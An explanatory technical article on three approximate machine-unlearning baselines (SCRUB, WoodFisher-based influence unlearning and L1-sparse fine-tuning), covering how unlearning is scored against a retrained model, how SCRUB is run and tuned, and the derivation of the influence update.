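# Three approximate unlearning baselines: SCRUB, WoodFisher and L1-sparse pruning

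## What unlearning tries to achieve and how it is scored

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work responded to privacy law, in particular the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the deletion of their data. Deleting a person's record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Researchers have since used unlearning for other purposes, such as undoing the effect of mislabelled, outdated or deliberately poisoned examples.

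Unlearning is difficult in deep neural networks. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that these networks memorise information about individual examples, and that the shape of their training loss makes it hard to trace how any single example affected the weights.

### The retrained model as a reference

The original model is the network trained on all the data. The forget set holds the examples whose influence unlearning must remove, and the retain set holds the rest of the training data. The retrained model is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the usual reference for success because its training never used the forget set, so its weights can carry no information specific to those examples.

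Retraining can take too long to be practical. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 42.15 minutes to retrain ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. That is manageable once, but larger models take far longer, and every new deletion request means retraining again. Splitting the data into shards and training a network on each reduces the work, because only the network whose shard contained the deleted example has to be retrained. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even this may take too much computation for some owners. Approximate unlearning instead changes the original model's weights directly, so that the result resembles the retrained model but takes far less computation to produce.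 SCRUB, influence unlearning and L1-sparse unlearning are all approximate methods.

"Resembles" needs some care, because retraining twice does not give the same network twice. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the final weights differ slightly each time. Formal definitions therefore compare distributions of models. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate, an unlearning algorithm succeeds to degree (ε, δ) if, for every set R of possible weights,

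Pr[retrained weights in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned weights in R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε and δ at zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure had produced them. SCRUB comes with no such guarantee, and for deep networks in general researchers fall back on measuring a handful of behaviours.

### Which examples to forget

The retrained model's behavior on the forget set depends heavily on how the experimenter chose that set. In class forgetting, the forget set is every training example of one class. In selective forgetting, it is some examples of one class. Kurmanji and colleagues, for instance, removed 100 examples of a single CIFAR-10 class, or 0.25% of their training data. In random forgetting, the experimenter draws examples from all classes, commonly 10% of the training set.

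After class forgetting on CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues' retrained model misclassified 100% of the forget set, because it had not trained on any examples of that class. After random forgetting of 10% of the data, the retrained model misclassified only 5.41% of the forget set, because it had trained on thousands of other images from the same classes and could generalise to most of the missing ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is harder to generalise on, the figure for random forgetting was 24.76%. Selective forgetting falls between these extremes, and the retrained model does better on the forget set when more of the class stays in the retain set.

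### The scores and one average worked in full

Forget error is the share of the forget set that the model misclassifies. Many papers, including Jia and colleagues', call it unlearning accuracy, which is confusing because a high value means many wrong answers. Retain accuracy is the share of the retain set that the model classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for images outside the training data. In class forgetting, Jia and colleagues exclude the forgotten class from the test images. Run time is how long the unlearning procedure takes, usually in minutes.

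The remaining common score comes from a membership inference attack, a test that uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. Jia and colleagues use a simple version based on the model's confidence in its predictions. They train a small predictor on equal numbers of retain-set examples, labeled as members, and test examples, labeled as non-members. Then they run the predictor on the forget set and report the percentage it labels as non-members.

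This number is easy to misread. For the retrained model under random forgetting it is 13.12%, which means that the predictor takes about 87% of the forget set for training data even though that model trained on none of it. So a score near 100% would be no triumph here, and the figure has meaning only beside the retrained model's. (Stronger attacks exist, and a later section covers them.)

Jia and colleagues compute a single score by taking the absolute difference from the retrained model on each of the four percentages and averaging the differences. They call this score the disparity average, though it is more commonly called the average gap. Their figures for fine-tuning, which continues the original model's training on the retain set, give the following result for CIFAR-10 with 10% random forgetting.

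| Score | Retrained model | Fine-tuning | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget error | 5.41% | 6.83% | 1.42 |
| Membership score | 13.12% | 14.97% | 1.85 |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00% | 96.61% | 3.39 |
| Test accuracy | 94.42% | 90.13% | 4.29 |

The four gaps sum to 10.95, so their average is 2.74. This average does not include run time. Fine-tuning took 2.33 minutes, about an eighteenth of the time for retraining.

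About 70% of this average gap of 2.74 comes from accuracy that the model lost on retained and unseen images, so the gap mostly reflects collateral damage. Methods with similar average gaps can also have opposite faults. In the same experiment, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, had an average gap of 4.26, and influence unlearning had one of 4.07. Gradient ascent had a forget error of 7.54%, above the reference, and lost 6.69 points of retain accuracy. Influence unlearning had a forget error of 2.03%, below the reference, and half of its total gap came from a membership score 8.05 points away from the retrained model's.

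An average gap measured on one forgetting task also does not hold for another. Under class forgetting on the same network and dataset, fine-tuning's average gap rose to 25.78, mainly because its forget error was 22.53%, compared with 100% for the retrained model.

### Two rival goals

All of this assumes that the retrained model is the right target. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that it depends on why someone wants the data gone. If the forget set reflects a harmful bias, the model should never reproduce the labels in it, and the best forget error is the highest one. If a user has asked for deletion on privacy grounds, the forget error should be only as high as the retrained model's. A model that does noticeably badly on one person's examples gives away that somebody made it forget them. (They also treat a third case, confusion between two classes caused by wrong labels, where success means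 that the confusion disappears.)

In class forgetting on CIFAR-10, the goals of removing a bias and protecting privacy coincide, because the retrained model gets everything in the forget set wrong. In random forgetting they differ. A forget error of 60% would be good for removing a bias but very bad for privacy, where the target is 5.41%. Methods therefore can't be ranked by forget error until the goal is stated.

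In 2026, Triantafillou and colleagues drew a related distinction between "untraining" and "unlearning". Untraining removes only the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and its reference is the usual retrained model. Unlearning treats those examples as samples of a wider concept or behaviour, so its reference is a model trained without any instance of that behaviour, including instances outside the forget set. Suppose the forget set contains two circles and a star, and the retain set contains many circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles but may fail on the star. After unlearning circles and stars, it should fail on both. The two tasks are the same when the forget set contains every instance of the behaviour, as in the standard example of class forgetting.

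For selective forgetting, the bias-removal score is an odd combination, since it rewards high error on the chosen examples together with undamaged test accuracy. Neither reference model would show both. The retrained model would get many of the chosen examples right, while a model with no trace of the class would also fail on similar test images. The score can still be useful, but it measures whether particular answers have been suppressed, which is narrower than removing whatever in the model produces them.

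### Objections to matching a retrained model

For privacy, matching the retrained model remains the dominant standard, and critics have attacked it from both sides.

Thudi and colleagues argue that closeness to a retrained model does not prove that anything has been unlearned. Training moves the weights in small steps, each based on the average gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) over a small batch of examples. Because different batches can give almost the same average, an owner with a log of the training run could replace each batch that contained the unwanted example with one that doesn't but produces nearly the same step. The owner could then present a plausible training history ending in the same weights, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. Under a definition based only on weights, the owner has unlearned the example without changing the model. They conclude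 that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, which an outsider would have to audit.

This is a serious objection to using a small gap as evidence of deletion in a dispute between an owner and a user. It matters less when researchers compare methods, because nobody is forging a training history and the reference is an ordinary retraining run. The unchanged original model would still show a gap in forget error against that run, because it normally classifies nearly all its training data correctly.

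In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) argue that closeness to the retrained model is not necessary either. Any training procedure that uses only the retain set yields a model free of the forget set, even if it differs from the procedure that produced the original model. Their extreme case is an untrained network with random weights, which contains nothing from the forget set but would score very poorly on any measure of similarity to the retrained model. Such a network is useless, and the accuracy scores are there to exclude it. Milder cases are harder to dismiss, because a different learning rate or training length can produce a different retrained model that could equally serve as the reference.

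Goel and colleagues also prove that two simple linear networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error yet differ sharply in fairness and in resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes. Two models that agree on four scores may therefore still differ in behaviour that those scores don't measure.

Results can depend on the training seed even when the procedure is fixed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that many studies start from a single trained model, and that repeating only the unlearning step with new seeds typically cannot make up for this. Its image-classification experiments use 75 training seeds.

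Language models are usually trained in stages, which adds a further complication. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that two models trained on the same datasets in a different order can diverge when the same unlearning procedure runs on both, so the procedure cannot make both match the same retrained model. They prove this for gradient ascent on linear regression, where the gap between the two models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they observe similar divergence in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their result covers methods that use gradients from the forget set alone. They leave open what happens with methods that also use the retain set, such as SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning.

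### The three methods and their names

SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to keep its outputs close to the original's on the retain set and move them away on the forget set. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set and makes that change in one step, using gradients from both sets. L1-sparse unlearning fine-tunes the original model on the retain set alone while penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values.

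SCRUB is Kurmanji and colleagues' loose acronym for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound". The names WoodFisher and L1-sparse pruning are more confusing.

Singh and Alistarh (2020) developed WoodFisher to compress networks, mainly by pruning, which means setting weights to zero. To find the weights whose removal would do the least damage, they needed the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Computing this inverse exactly is infeasible for a large network, so they replaced the Hessian with the empirical Fisher, an average built from per-example gradients, and inverted that step by step with a formula called the Woodbury identity.

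Influence unlearning needs the same inverse for a different purpose, and Jia and colleagues used the WoodFisher estimate to get it. Influence unlearning then came to be called WoodFisher too. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025), for example, describes its influence-unlearning baseline in a single sentence, as a method that uses WoodFisher. In a table of unlearning results, a row headed "WoodFisher" normally means influence unlearning, which shifts the weights without pruning any of them, so the network stays as dense as before.

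"L1-sparse", also from Jia and colleagues, is named after its L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty shrinks unimportant weights towards zero during fine-tuning, but the method has no cut-off that forces them to zero. The same paper proposes a separate method, "prune first, then unlearn", which deletes weights before unlearning starts. Later work sometimes conflates the two methods. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, describes its L1-sparse baseline as pruning followed by fine-tuning. Comparing results under this label therefore requires checking which method was run.

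### Simpler baselines

Most comparisons also include three simpler methods. One is fine-tuning, which relies on catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when training continues on other data. Jia and colleagues ran it for ten epochs, or passes through the retain set, as did Kurmanji and colleagues. Fine-tuning is the natural control for L1-sparse unlearning, which becomes plain fine-tuning when the penalty is zero.

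Gradient ascent, which some papers call NegGrad, moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the forget set. It is very fast, taking 0.31 minutes in the random-forgetting experiment above, but it uses no retained data, so nothing in the method protects accuracy outside the forget set.

NegGrad+ adds that protection. Kurmanji and colleagues, who proposed it as a stronger version of NegGrad, minimise

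β × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set),

where β lies between 0 and 1. They set β to 0.95 in small experiments and 0.9999 in larger ones, and warn that small values quickly make training blow up. SCRUB has a similar pull in two directions, but on the forget set it pushes the outputs away from the original model's outputs, where NegGrad+ pushes against the labels.

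These baselines are still in regular use. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, includes fine-tuning, gradient ascent, L1-sparse unlearning and SCRUB among the baselines, and *RULER* (2026) compares gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB. However, the settings for the same method can differ between papers. Kurmanji and colleagues tuned NegGrad+ for a high forget error that left the retain and validation errors intact. *RULER* gives NegGrad+ a balancing weight of 0.6 and uses the same learning rate for all four methods on every dataset.

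## How to run SCRUB, and what it needs to work

SCRUB has more settings than the simpler baselines: two loss weights, two batch sizes, two epoch counts and a stopping rule. It uses two copies of the original model, a teacher that stays frozen and a student that is trained. Kurmanji and colleagues describe the student as selectively disobeying the teacher, since it should depart from the teacher's answers only on the forget set. After training, the student is the unlearned model, and the owner can discard the teacher.

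### The objective, term by term

For each image, both models give a probability for every class. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. SCRUB measures their disagreement with the KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / q_k), summed over the classes k,

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The order matters. With the teacher first, the divergence becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to a class that the teacher favours.

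SCRUB then minimises

α × (average KL on the retain set) + γ × (average cross-entropy on the retain set) − (average KL on the forget set).

The α term keeps the student's full set of probabilities close to the teacher's on retained images. The γ term is the ordinary training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. The last term has a minus sign, so minimising the expression increases the disagreement between student and teacher on the forget set. This last term uses the teacher's outputs and no labels.

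Kurmanji and colleagues started with the forget term alone. It raised the forget error but also reduced accuracy on the retain set, so they added the α term and then the cross-entropy. In their tests, the cross-entropy protected accuracy slightly but consistently, though it sometimes lowered the forget error. They tried values from 0.1 to 3 for both α and γ. The retain error stayed low throughout, and several combinations gave good forget and test errors.

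### A worked example

Suppose the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) over three classes and the student outputs (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The first class contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.365. Each of the other two contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) = −0.069. The KL divergence is therefore 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23.

Training changes these probabilities through the logits, the raw scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities. Only the part −Σ p_k ln q_k depends on the student, and ln q_k equals the logit z_k minus the logarithm of Σ exp(z_j). Differentiating with respect to z_k gives

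q_k − p_k,

the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example the gradient is (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). If the image is in the retain set, training moves against the gradient, which raises the first logit and brings the student back towards the teacher. If the image is in the forget set, training moves along the gradient and lowers the first logit further.

### What moves the first step

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so q equals p and the gradient is zero in every logit and therefore in every weight. Kurmanji and colleagues' pseudocode nevertheless begins with an epoch of ascent on the forget set. If run as written, with nothing else acting on the weights, that epoch would leave the student unchanged.

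They do not discuss this, but two parts of their set-up can make the copies' outputs differ. One is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals by their mean and variance. In training mode the layer computes these statistics from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages saved during earlier training. If the student is in training mode and the frozen teacher is in evaluation mode, identical weights give different outputs, and the KL gradient is no longer zero. The difference should be largest in class forgetting, where all the images in a forget batch belong to one class and the batch statistics are far from the saved averages.

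The other is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update regardless of the loss. Under plain gradient descent the effect is tiny. With the paper's large-scale settings, a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay constant of 0.0005, one update shrinks a weight by 0.000025%. The effect is much larger under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. The common version of Adam adds the decay to the gradient, so when the loss contributes no gradient, the first step moves nearly every weight towards zero by about the full learning rate.

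If neither is active, the first descent epoch moves the student away from the teacher, because the cross-entropy gradient is the student's probabilities minus the true label, which is not zero for a copy of the teacher. For an image of the first class in the example, the gradient would start at (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) writes SCRUB as a single formula in which the even-numbered epochs are the descent epochs. If the count starts at zero, that version begins with the retain set and avoids the problem.

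Once the copies differ a little, ascent amplifies the difference. The speed depends on the teacher's confidence, because a small change in a logit changes that class's probability in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.09 at p = 0.90 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the model's outputs are slowest to start changing on training images it classifies very confidently. A simple check is to measure the average KL on the forget set after the first ascent epoch, with both models in evaluation mode; if it is still zero, the epoch had no effect.

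Leaving batch normalisation in training mode can also make accuracy collapse. *PURGE* (2026), which proposes a different unlearning method, reports early runs on CIFAR-10 that fell to 21.6% test accuracy within a few hundred iterations. Forget batches from a single class had overwritten the stored averages, and switching the layers to evaluation mode fixed the problem at once. According to the paper, the same failure may affect any method that uses one-class batches, and researchers rarely document it. Applying this fix to SCRUB also removes one of the things that gets it started, so it makes sense to begin with a descent epoch.

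### The schedule

Minimising all three terms together makes the loss oscillate. The same weights serve both sets, so an update that pushes the student away from the teacher on forgotten images also disturbs its outputs on similar retained images, and the update that repairs these undoes part of the forgetting. Kurmanji and colleagues compare this to training generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks with opposed objectives, where researchers also alternate between the two sides. Their procedure separates the terms in time:

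1. Copy the original model's weights into the student and freeze the teacher.
2. Run one epoch of gradient ascent on the forget set, using only the forget term.
3. Run one epoch of gradient descent on the retain set, using the α and γ terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Finish with further epochs of descent only, to restore accuracy on the retain set.

"Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" calls an ascent epoch a "max-step" and a descent epoch a "min-step". These names can mislead, because each "step" contains many weight updates. The paper's settings for ResNet are below. Lacuna-10 is a set of face photographs of ten celebrities. CIFAR-5 and Lacuna-5 are small versions of CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, with five classes of 100 training images each.

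| Forgetting task | Ascent epochs | Forget batch | Descent epochs | Retain batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class | 2 | 512 | 3 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10, selective | 5 | 16 | 5 | 64 |
| CIFAR-5, selective | 10 | 32 | 10 | 32 |
| Lacuna-10, class | 5 | 128 | 5 | 128 |
| Lacuna-10, selective | 4 | 32 | 4 | 32 |
| Lacuna-5, selective | 5 | 32 | 10 | 32 |

The batch sizes control the balance between ascent and descent because they set the number of updates per epoch. Kurmanji and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. In class forgetting, the forget set has about 4,000 images, so a batch size of 512 gives 8 updates per ascent epoch and 16 in total, compared with roughly 850 descent updates. In selective forgetting, the forget set has 100 images, so a batch size of 16 gives 7 updates per ascent epoch and 35 in total, compared with about 3,100 descent updates. All the direct forgetting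 therefore happens in a few dozen updates, and changing the forget batch size changes the strength of unlearning even if the number of epochs stays the same.

The descent count in the pseudocode includes the descent epochs in the alternating rounds. On that reading, six of the twelve settings that Kurmanji and colleagues list across their two networks have no descent-only phase, because the ascent and descent counts are equal. This is hard to reconcile with their ablation on CIFAR-5 with ResNet, where equal numbers of ascent and descent epochs never reached a good balance, since they list ten of each for that task. They also found that ascent alone damages accuracy on retained and validation images, and that too few ascent epochs let the error on the forget set fall again. The published counts are best treated as a starting point for tuning.

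Kurmanji and colleagues start the learning rate at 0.0005 and reduce it by a factor of ten after a number of epochs. They call this decay crucial for controlling the oscillation. This makes sense because smaller updates late in the run leave less for the next epoch to undo. Weight decay is 0.1 in the small experiments and 0.0005 in the large ones, and momentum is 0.9. Adam worked better than stochastic gradient descent on the small datasets, but either worked on the large ones. They tuned for a high forget error while keeping the retain and validation errors at the original model's levels.

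Most of the computation happens in the descent epochs, each of which passes through the whole retain set. SCRUB ran five to eight times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10 and two to three times faster on Lacuna-10. The teacher never changes and these experiments didn't randomly alter the images, so an owner could compute the teacher's outputs once and store them.

### Why the ascent has to stop

The forget term has no upper bound. If the teacher's output probabilities stay at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the student's probability for the first class falls from 0.60 to 0.01, the KL divergence rises from 0.23 to 3.82. It reaches 7.96 at a probability of 0.0001 and keeps growing as the probability approaches zero.

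The gradient also grows in magnitude, from −0.30 to −0.89 and then to nearly −0.90 in the first logit, so the ascent is strongest on images that the student already gets wrong. An image counts as misclassified as soon as another class has a higher probability, so further ascent on it leaves the forget error unchanged but continues to change weights that retained images depend on.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe the underlying difficulty as one of missing targets. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to its value under a retrained model, which nobody knows without retraining. In their own summary of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues use SCRUB to illustrate that no single stopping time suits the whole forget set, because different examples reach their targets at different points in the run and then overshoot.

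One response is to give the forgotten images a target. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) argue that making a model worse on the forget set is different from making it behave as though it had never been trained on those examples, and that SCRUB only makes it worse. They instead run the original model on held-out images of the same classes, average its predictions, and train the model towards that average on the forget set. This is descent towards a fixed distribution, so it slows down as the model gets close. But because the target is an average over a batch, an unusual image and a typical one in the same batch get the same target, although a retrained model might classify one correctly and the other wrongly.

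### Replacing the KL divergence

*f-SCRUB* (Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian, 2025) makes a smaller change. It keeps SCRUB's structure but measures disagreement with other f-divergences instead of the KL divergence. An f-divergence has the form Σ q_k × f(p_k / q_k), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence.

A follow-up by overlapping authors explains the reasoning and supplies numbers. Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-FUM*, adapt the idea to federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Besides KL they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, and the chi-squared divergence, which sums squared differences divided by a probability. With SCRUB's order of teacher first and the same teacher as before, the three behave very differently:

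| Student's probabilities | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| (0.01, 0.495, 0.495) | 3.82 | 1.00 | 80.0 |
| (0.0001, 0.49995, 0.49995) | 7.96 | 1.05 | 8,099 |

The Jensen-Shannon values use Karimian and colleagues' scaling, which is twice the common one, and cannot exceed 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. They argue that this ceiling limits how far the ascent can carry the weights and makes the later recovery easier. The gradients in the last row support this. The Jensen-Shannon gradient in the first logit is about −0.0009, against −0.90 for KL, so with Jensen-Shannon the ascent on that image has practically stopped. In ascent through the logits, the measure helps because its gradient vanishes when the two distributions barely overlap, although Karimian and colleagues also credit it with useful gradients in that case. Chi-squared limits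 the ascent even less than KL does. All three measures have zero gradient when student and teacher agree, so none of them solves the problem of the first step.

Karimian and colleagues ran the most direct test for SCRUB, an experiment with a single client, which amounts to ordinary centralised unlearning. They kept KL on the retain set and compared KL with Jensen-Shannon on the forget set, using five forget sets and two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Jensen-Shannon gave a smaller spread between runs in nine of the ten comparisons, but it did not give better models overall. For the stronger starting model, which had a test error of 4%, KL left a lower average test error on four of the five forget sets. For example, after removal of 500 examples from each of two classes, the error was 26.27% with KL and 34.23% with Jensen-Shannon.

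Karimian and colleagues still favour Jensen-Shannon because, they argue, KL never wins with both a low spread and an undamaged model. The two-class case does have a low spread, at 0.09 points against 0.40, so their conclusion depends on treating a model with 26% error as too damaged to compare. Few of the ten comparisons would count by that standard. Their schedule was deliberately harsh, with two ascent epochs, a descent epoch after each, and one more descent epoch at the end, and even the lowest error was 18.64%.

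The federated results are more favourable, though also mixed. When a client with backdoored data was removed from a group of five, Jensen-Shannon reached 77.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and KL reached 68.26%. When a client with clean data was removed from a group of ten, KL reached 73.74% and Jensen-Shannon 63.16%.

These comparisons may also understate how unstable SCRUB is. Karimian and colleagues' formula puts the student's distribution first, the reverse of SCRUB's order. In that order, the KL divergence cannot exceed a limit set by the teacher's smallest probability. That limit would be 3.0 in the example above. If their code follows the formula, their KL version is less prone to instability than the original. The evidence so far supports using Jensen-Shannon to make runs more repeatable, but it is still unclear whether it gives a better unlearned model.

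### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

SCRUB is designed to make the forget error as high as possible, which suits removing a bias. For privacy, this can overshoot, so Kurmanji and colleagues add a procedure called rewinding, which chooses the stopping point afterwards. They call the result SCRUB+R.

Choosing which SCRUB checkpoint to keep requires a validation set with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only images of one class, so must the validation set. The owner runs SCRUB as usual and saves a checkpoint after every epoch. At the end, the owner measures the final student's error on the validation set. The unlearned model is the saved checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. This works because the forget error grows the longer SCRUB runs, as *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) notes.

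The reference stands in for the error of a retrained model. The argument is that by the end of the run the student has forgotten as much as it ever will, so whatever it gets right on validation images comes from generalisation. This is plausible, but pushing the student away from the teacher on 100 images of a class may also damage its predictions on other images of that class, including the validation images. The reference would then be too high, and rewinding would stop too late.

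To test the effect on privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues used a basic membership inference attack. They trained a logistic regression on the unlearned model's losses to separate forget-set examples from test examples of the same class, and measured its accuracy on losses held back from its training. An accuracy of 50% means that the attacker is guessing. The figures are therefore not comparable with Jia and colleagues' membership score. For selective forgetting of 100 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet, the results were:

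| Model | Forget error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00% | 65.3% |
| SCRUB | 71.67% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 19.33% | 58.7% |
| Retrained model | 29.33% | 54.0% |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. Its forget error was more than twice the retrained model's, and an unusually high loss exposes an example as reliably as an unusually low one. Rewinding brought the attack's accuracy most of the way down to the retrained model's level. The remaining difference of 4.7 points is not much larger than the three or four points by which chance alone shifts the accuracy of a single run with 100 forgotten images and 100 test images.

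The forget errors are less reassuring. After rewinding, they average ten points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 14.64 points over three seeds, so individual runs ended with very different errors. Part of the reason is that a five-round schedule leaves few checkpoints to choose from. Very small forget sets also make rewinding harder. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed 10 images from a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, rewinding lowered the forget error only from 45% to 40%, against 19% for retraining. With 20 images, it lowered the error from 29% to 23%, against 19.5% for retraining.

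Rewinding helps most when the forget set is a small part of its class, because the retrained model's error on the forget set is then low and SCRUB easily overshoots it. In class forgetting, rewinding is unnecessary because the target error is 100%, which SCRUB can't overshoot.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint cannot repair a forget error that ends too low, because earlier checkpoints usually have even lower errors. Kurmanji and colleagues report this failure and attribute it to their tuning, which is meant to preserve retain and validation accuracy and can therefore end the ascent too soon. Running SCRUB again with a stronger ascent, for example with more rounds or a smaller forget batch, can fix this but may reduce accuracy.

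Matching the error may also be too coarse a goal. On Lacuna-10 with All-CNN, a small convolutional network, SCRUB's forget error after selective forgetting was 0.00%, nearly the same as the retrained model's 0.33%. The attack still reached 57.7% on SCRUB's model and 52.0% on the retrained one. An image can keep the right label while its loss remains unusually low, and rewinding does not take the loss into account. Choosing one checkpoint also cannot resolve Georgiev and colleagues' objection about individual examples, since the total error may be right even if the model misclassifies the wrong images.

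### What SCRUB takes for granted

Kurmanji and colleagues describe SCRUB as "unbound" from limiting assumptions, and the name refers to this. They mean the assumptions of earlier methods, which supposed that the ideal weights lie close to the original ones. This required stable training and a small forget set, and some methods needed these conditions for their formal guarantees. SCRUB uses no such approximation, so the claim is fair in that sense. In practice, the method still depends on several conditions.

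SCRUB needs the labeled retain set for every descent epoch and the forget set for every ascent epoch. An owner who has kept only the model cannot run it, and neither can one who deleted the user's records as soon as the request arrived. This requirement is stricter than that of gradient ascent, which doesn't use the retain set, or fine-tuning, which doesn't use the forget set.

The teacher must also be right about the retained data. In most of Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments the original model had a retain error of zero, so the α and γ terms pulled the same way. They conflict when the teacher is wrong, as can happen if poisoned examples in the forget set have spoiled its predictions on clean ones. For a single retained image whose output training could set freely, the two terms balance where the student's probabilities equal

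(α × teacher's probabilities + γ × correct label) / (α + γ).

Suppose the correct answer is the first class and the teacher's output is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). If α equals γ, the student settles at about (0.53, 0.45, 0.03) and narrowly predicts the correct class. If α is twice γ, it settles at about (0.37, 0.60, 0.03) and repeats the teacher's mistake. The finding that α and γ hardly matter comes from models that fitted their retained data almost perfectly, and it may not hold for a teacher that makes many such mistakes.

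More fundamentally, SCRUB requires that what the model knows about the forget set can be separated from what it knows about the retained data. The alternating schedule can work only if some set of weights makes the model disagree with the teacher on the forget set and agree with it on the retained data. When the two sets contain similar images of the same class, the ascent and descent epochs work against each other on the same features. For example, in Karimian and colleagues' single-client experiment, which left little time for recovery, removing 500 examples from each of five classes raised the stronger model's test error from 4% to about 60% with either divergence. More descent would have lowered that error somewhat, but it might also have restored part of what the ascent removed.

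The teacher's outputs on retained images can also reflect the forget set. Suppose a classifier must forget all its cat pictures. The teacher may give a retained picture of a dog a 5% probability of being a cat, while a model that never saw a cat would give that class a probability near zero. The α term trains the student to keep the 5%. Retain error can be low either way, so the usual scores would not reveal the difference.

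Rewinding also requires validation data that matches the forget set. This is easy to get on CIFAR-10, where Kurmanji and colleagues had 10,000 validation images and could select those of the right class. It is much harder when the forget set is one person's photographs or medical records, because held-out data with the same distribution may not exist, and using data that is only similar makes the reference approximate. Mirlach and colleagues' method also needs matching data, in the form of held-out images of the same classes throughout training.

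SCRUB does not need the mathematical assumptions that Kurmanji and colleagues criticised, but it still depends on certain properties of the data and the teacher. An owner can check whether both sets are available and whether the teacher is accurate on the retain set. Poor separability shows up only indirectly, when the forget error will not rise unless the retain or test error rises too. Kurmanji and colleagues call the lack of theoretical guarantees an important limitation that may make SCRUB unsuitable for some applications.

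## How to remove data with a WoodFisher estimate, and when the estimate holds

Unlike SCRUB, influence unlearning involves no further training. It takes a single step, computed from a formula in which Jia and colleagues use the WoodFisher estimate of the inverse Hessian. Both the formula and the estimate can go wrong, and an example with four numbers shows most of the ways this can happen.

### Deriving the update

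Jia and colleagues attach an adjustable weight to every training example. For N examples the training loss becomes

L(w, θ) = Σ w_i × ℓ_i(θ), summed over the examples i,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i, w_i is that example's weight, and θ is the full set of network weights. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1/N. Training without k of the examples gives those a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1/(N − k). Write θ(w) for the minimiser, the network weights with the lowest loss for a given set of example weights. Unlearning then means estimating how far θ(w) moves when the example weights change from the first setting to the second.

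At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

Σ w_i × ∇ℓ_i(θ(w)) = 0.

This is true for every choice of example weights, so the sum has to stay at zero when one of them, w_i, increases slightly. The increase adds a little of ∇ℓ_i to the sum. It also moves the minimiser, which changes the sum by the Hessian H times the movement. The two changes must cancel, which gives

dθ/dw_i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

Multiplying each of these rates by the change in that example's weight and adding up the results gives the update:

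θ_unlearned − θ_original ≈ H⁻¹ × Σ (1/N − w_i) ∇ℓ_i.

The formula uses the Hessian and gradients computed at the original model's weights. The result is approximate because these values change as the weights move.

The sum has a simpler form. The part with 1/N is the average gradient over all the training data, and the part with w_i is the average gradient over the retain set. The step is therefore

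H⁻¹ × (average gradient on all the data − average gradient on the retain set).

If training reached a minimum, the first average is zero, and the remaining term is a Newton step on the retain set. That single step would minimize the retain loss if the loss were a quadratic bowl with curvature H.

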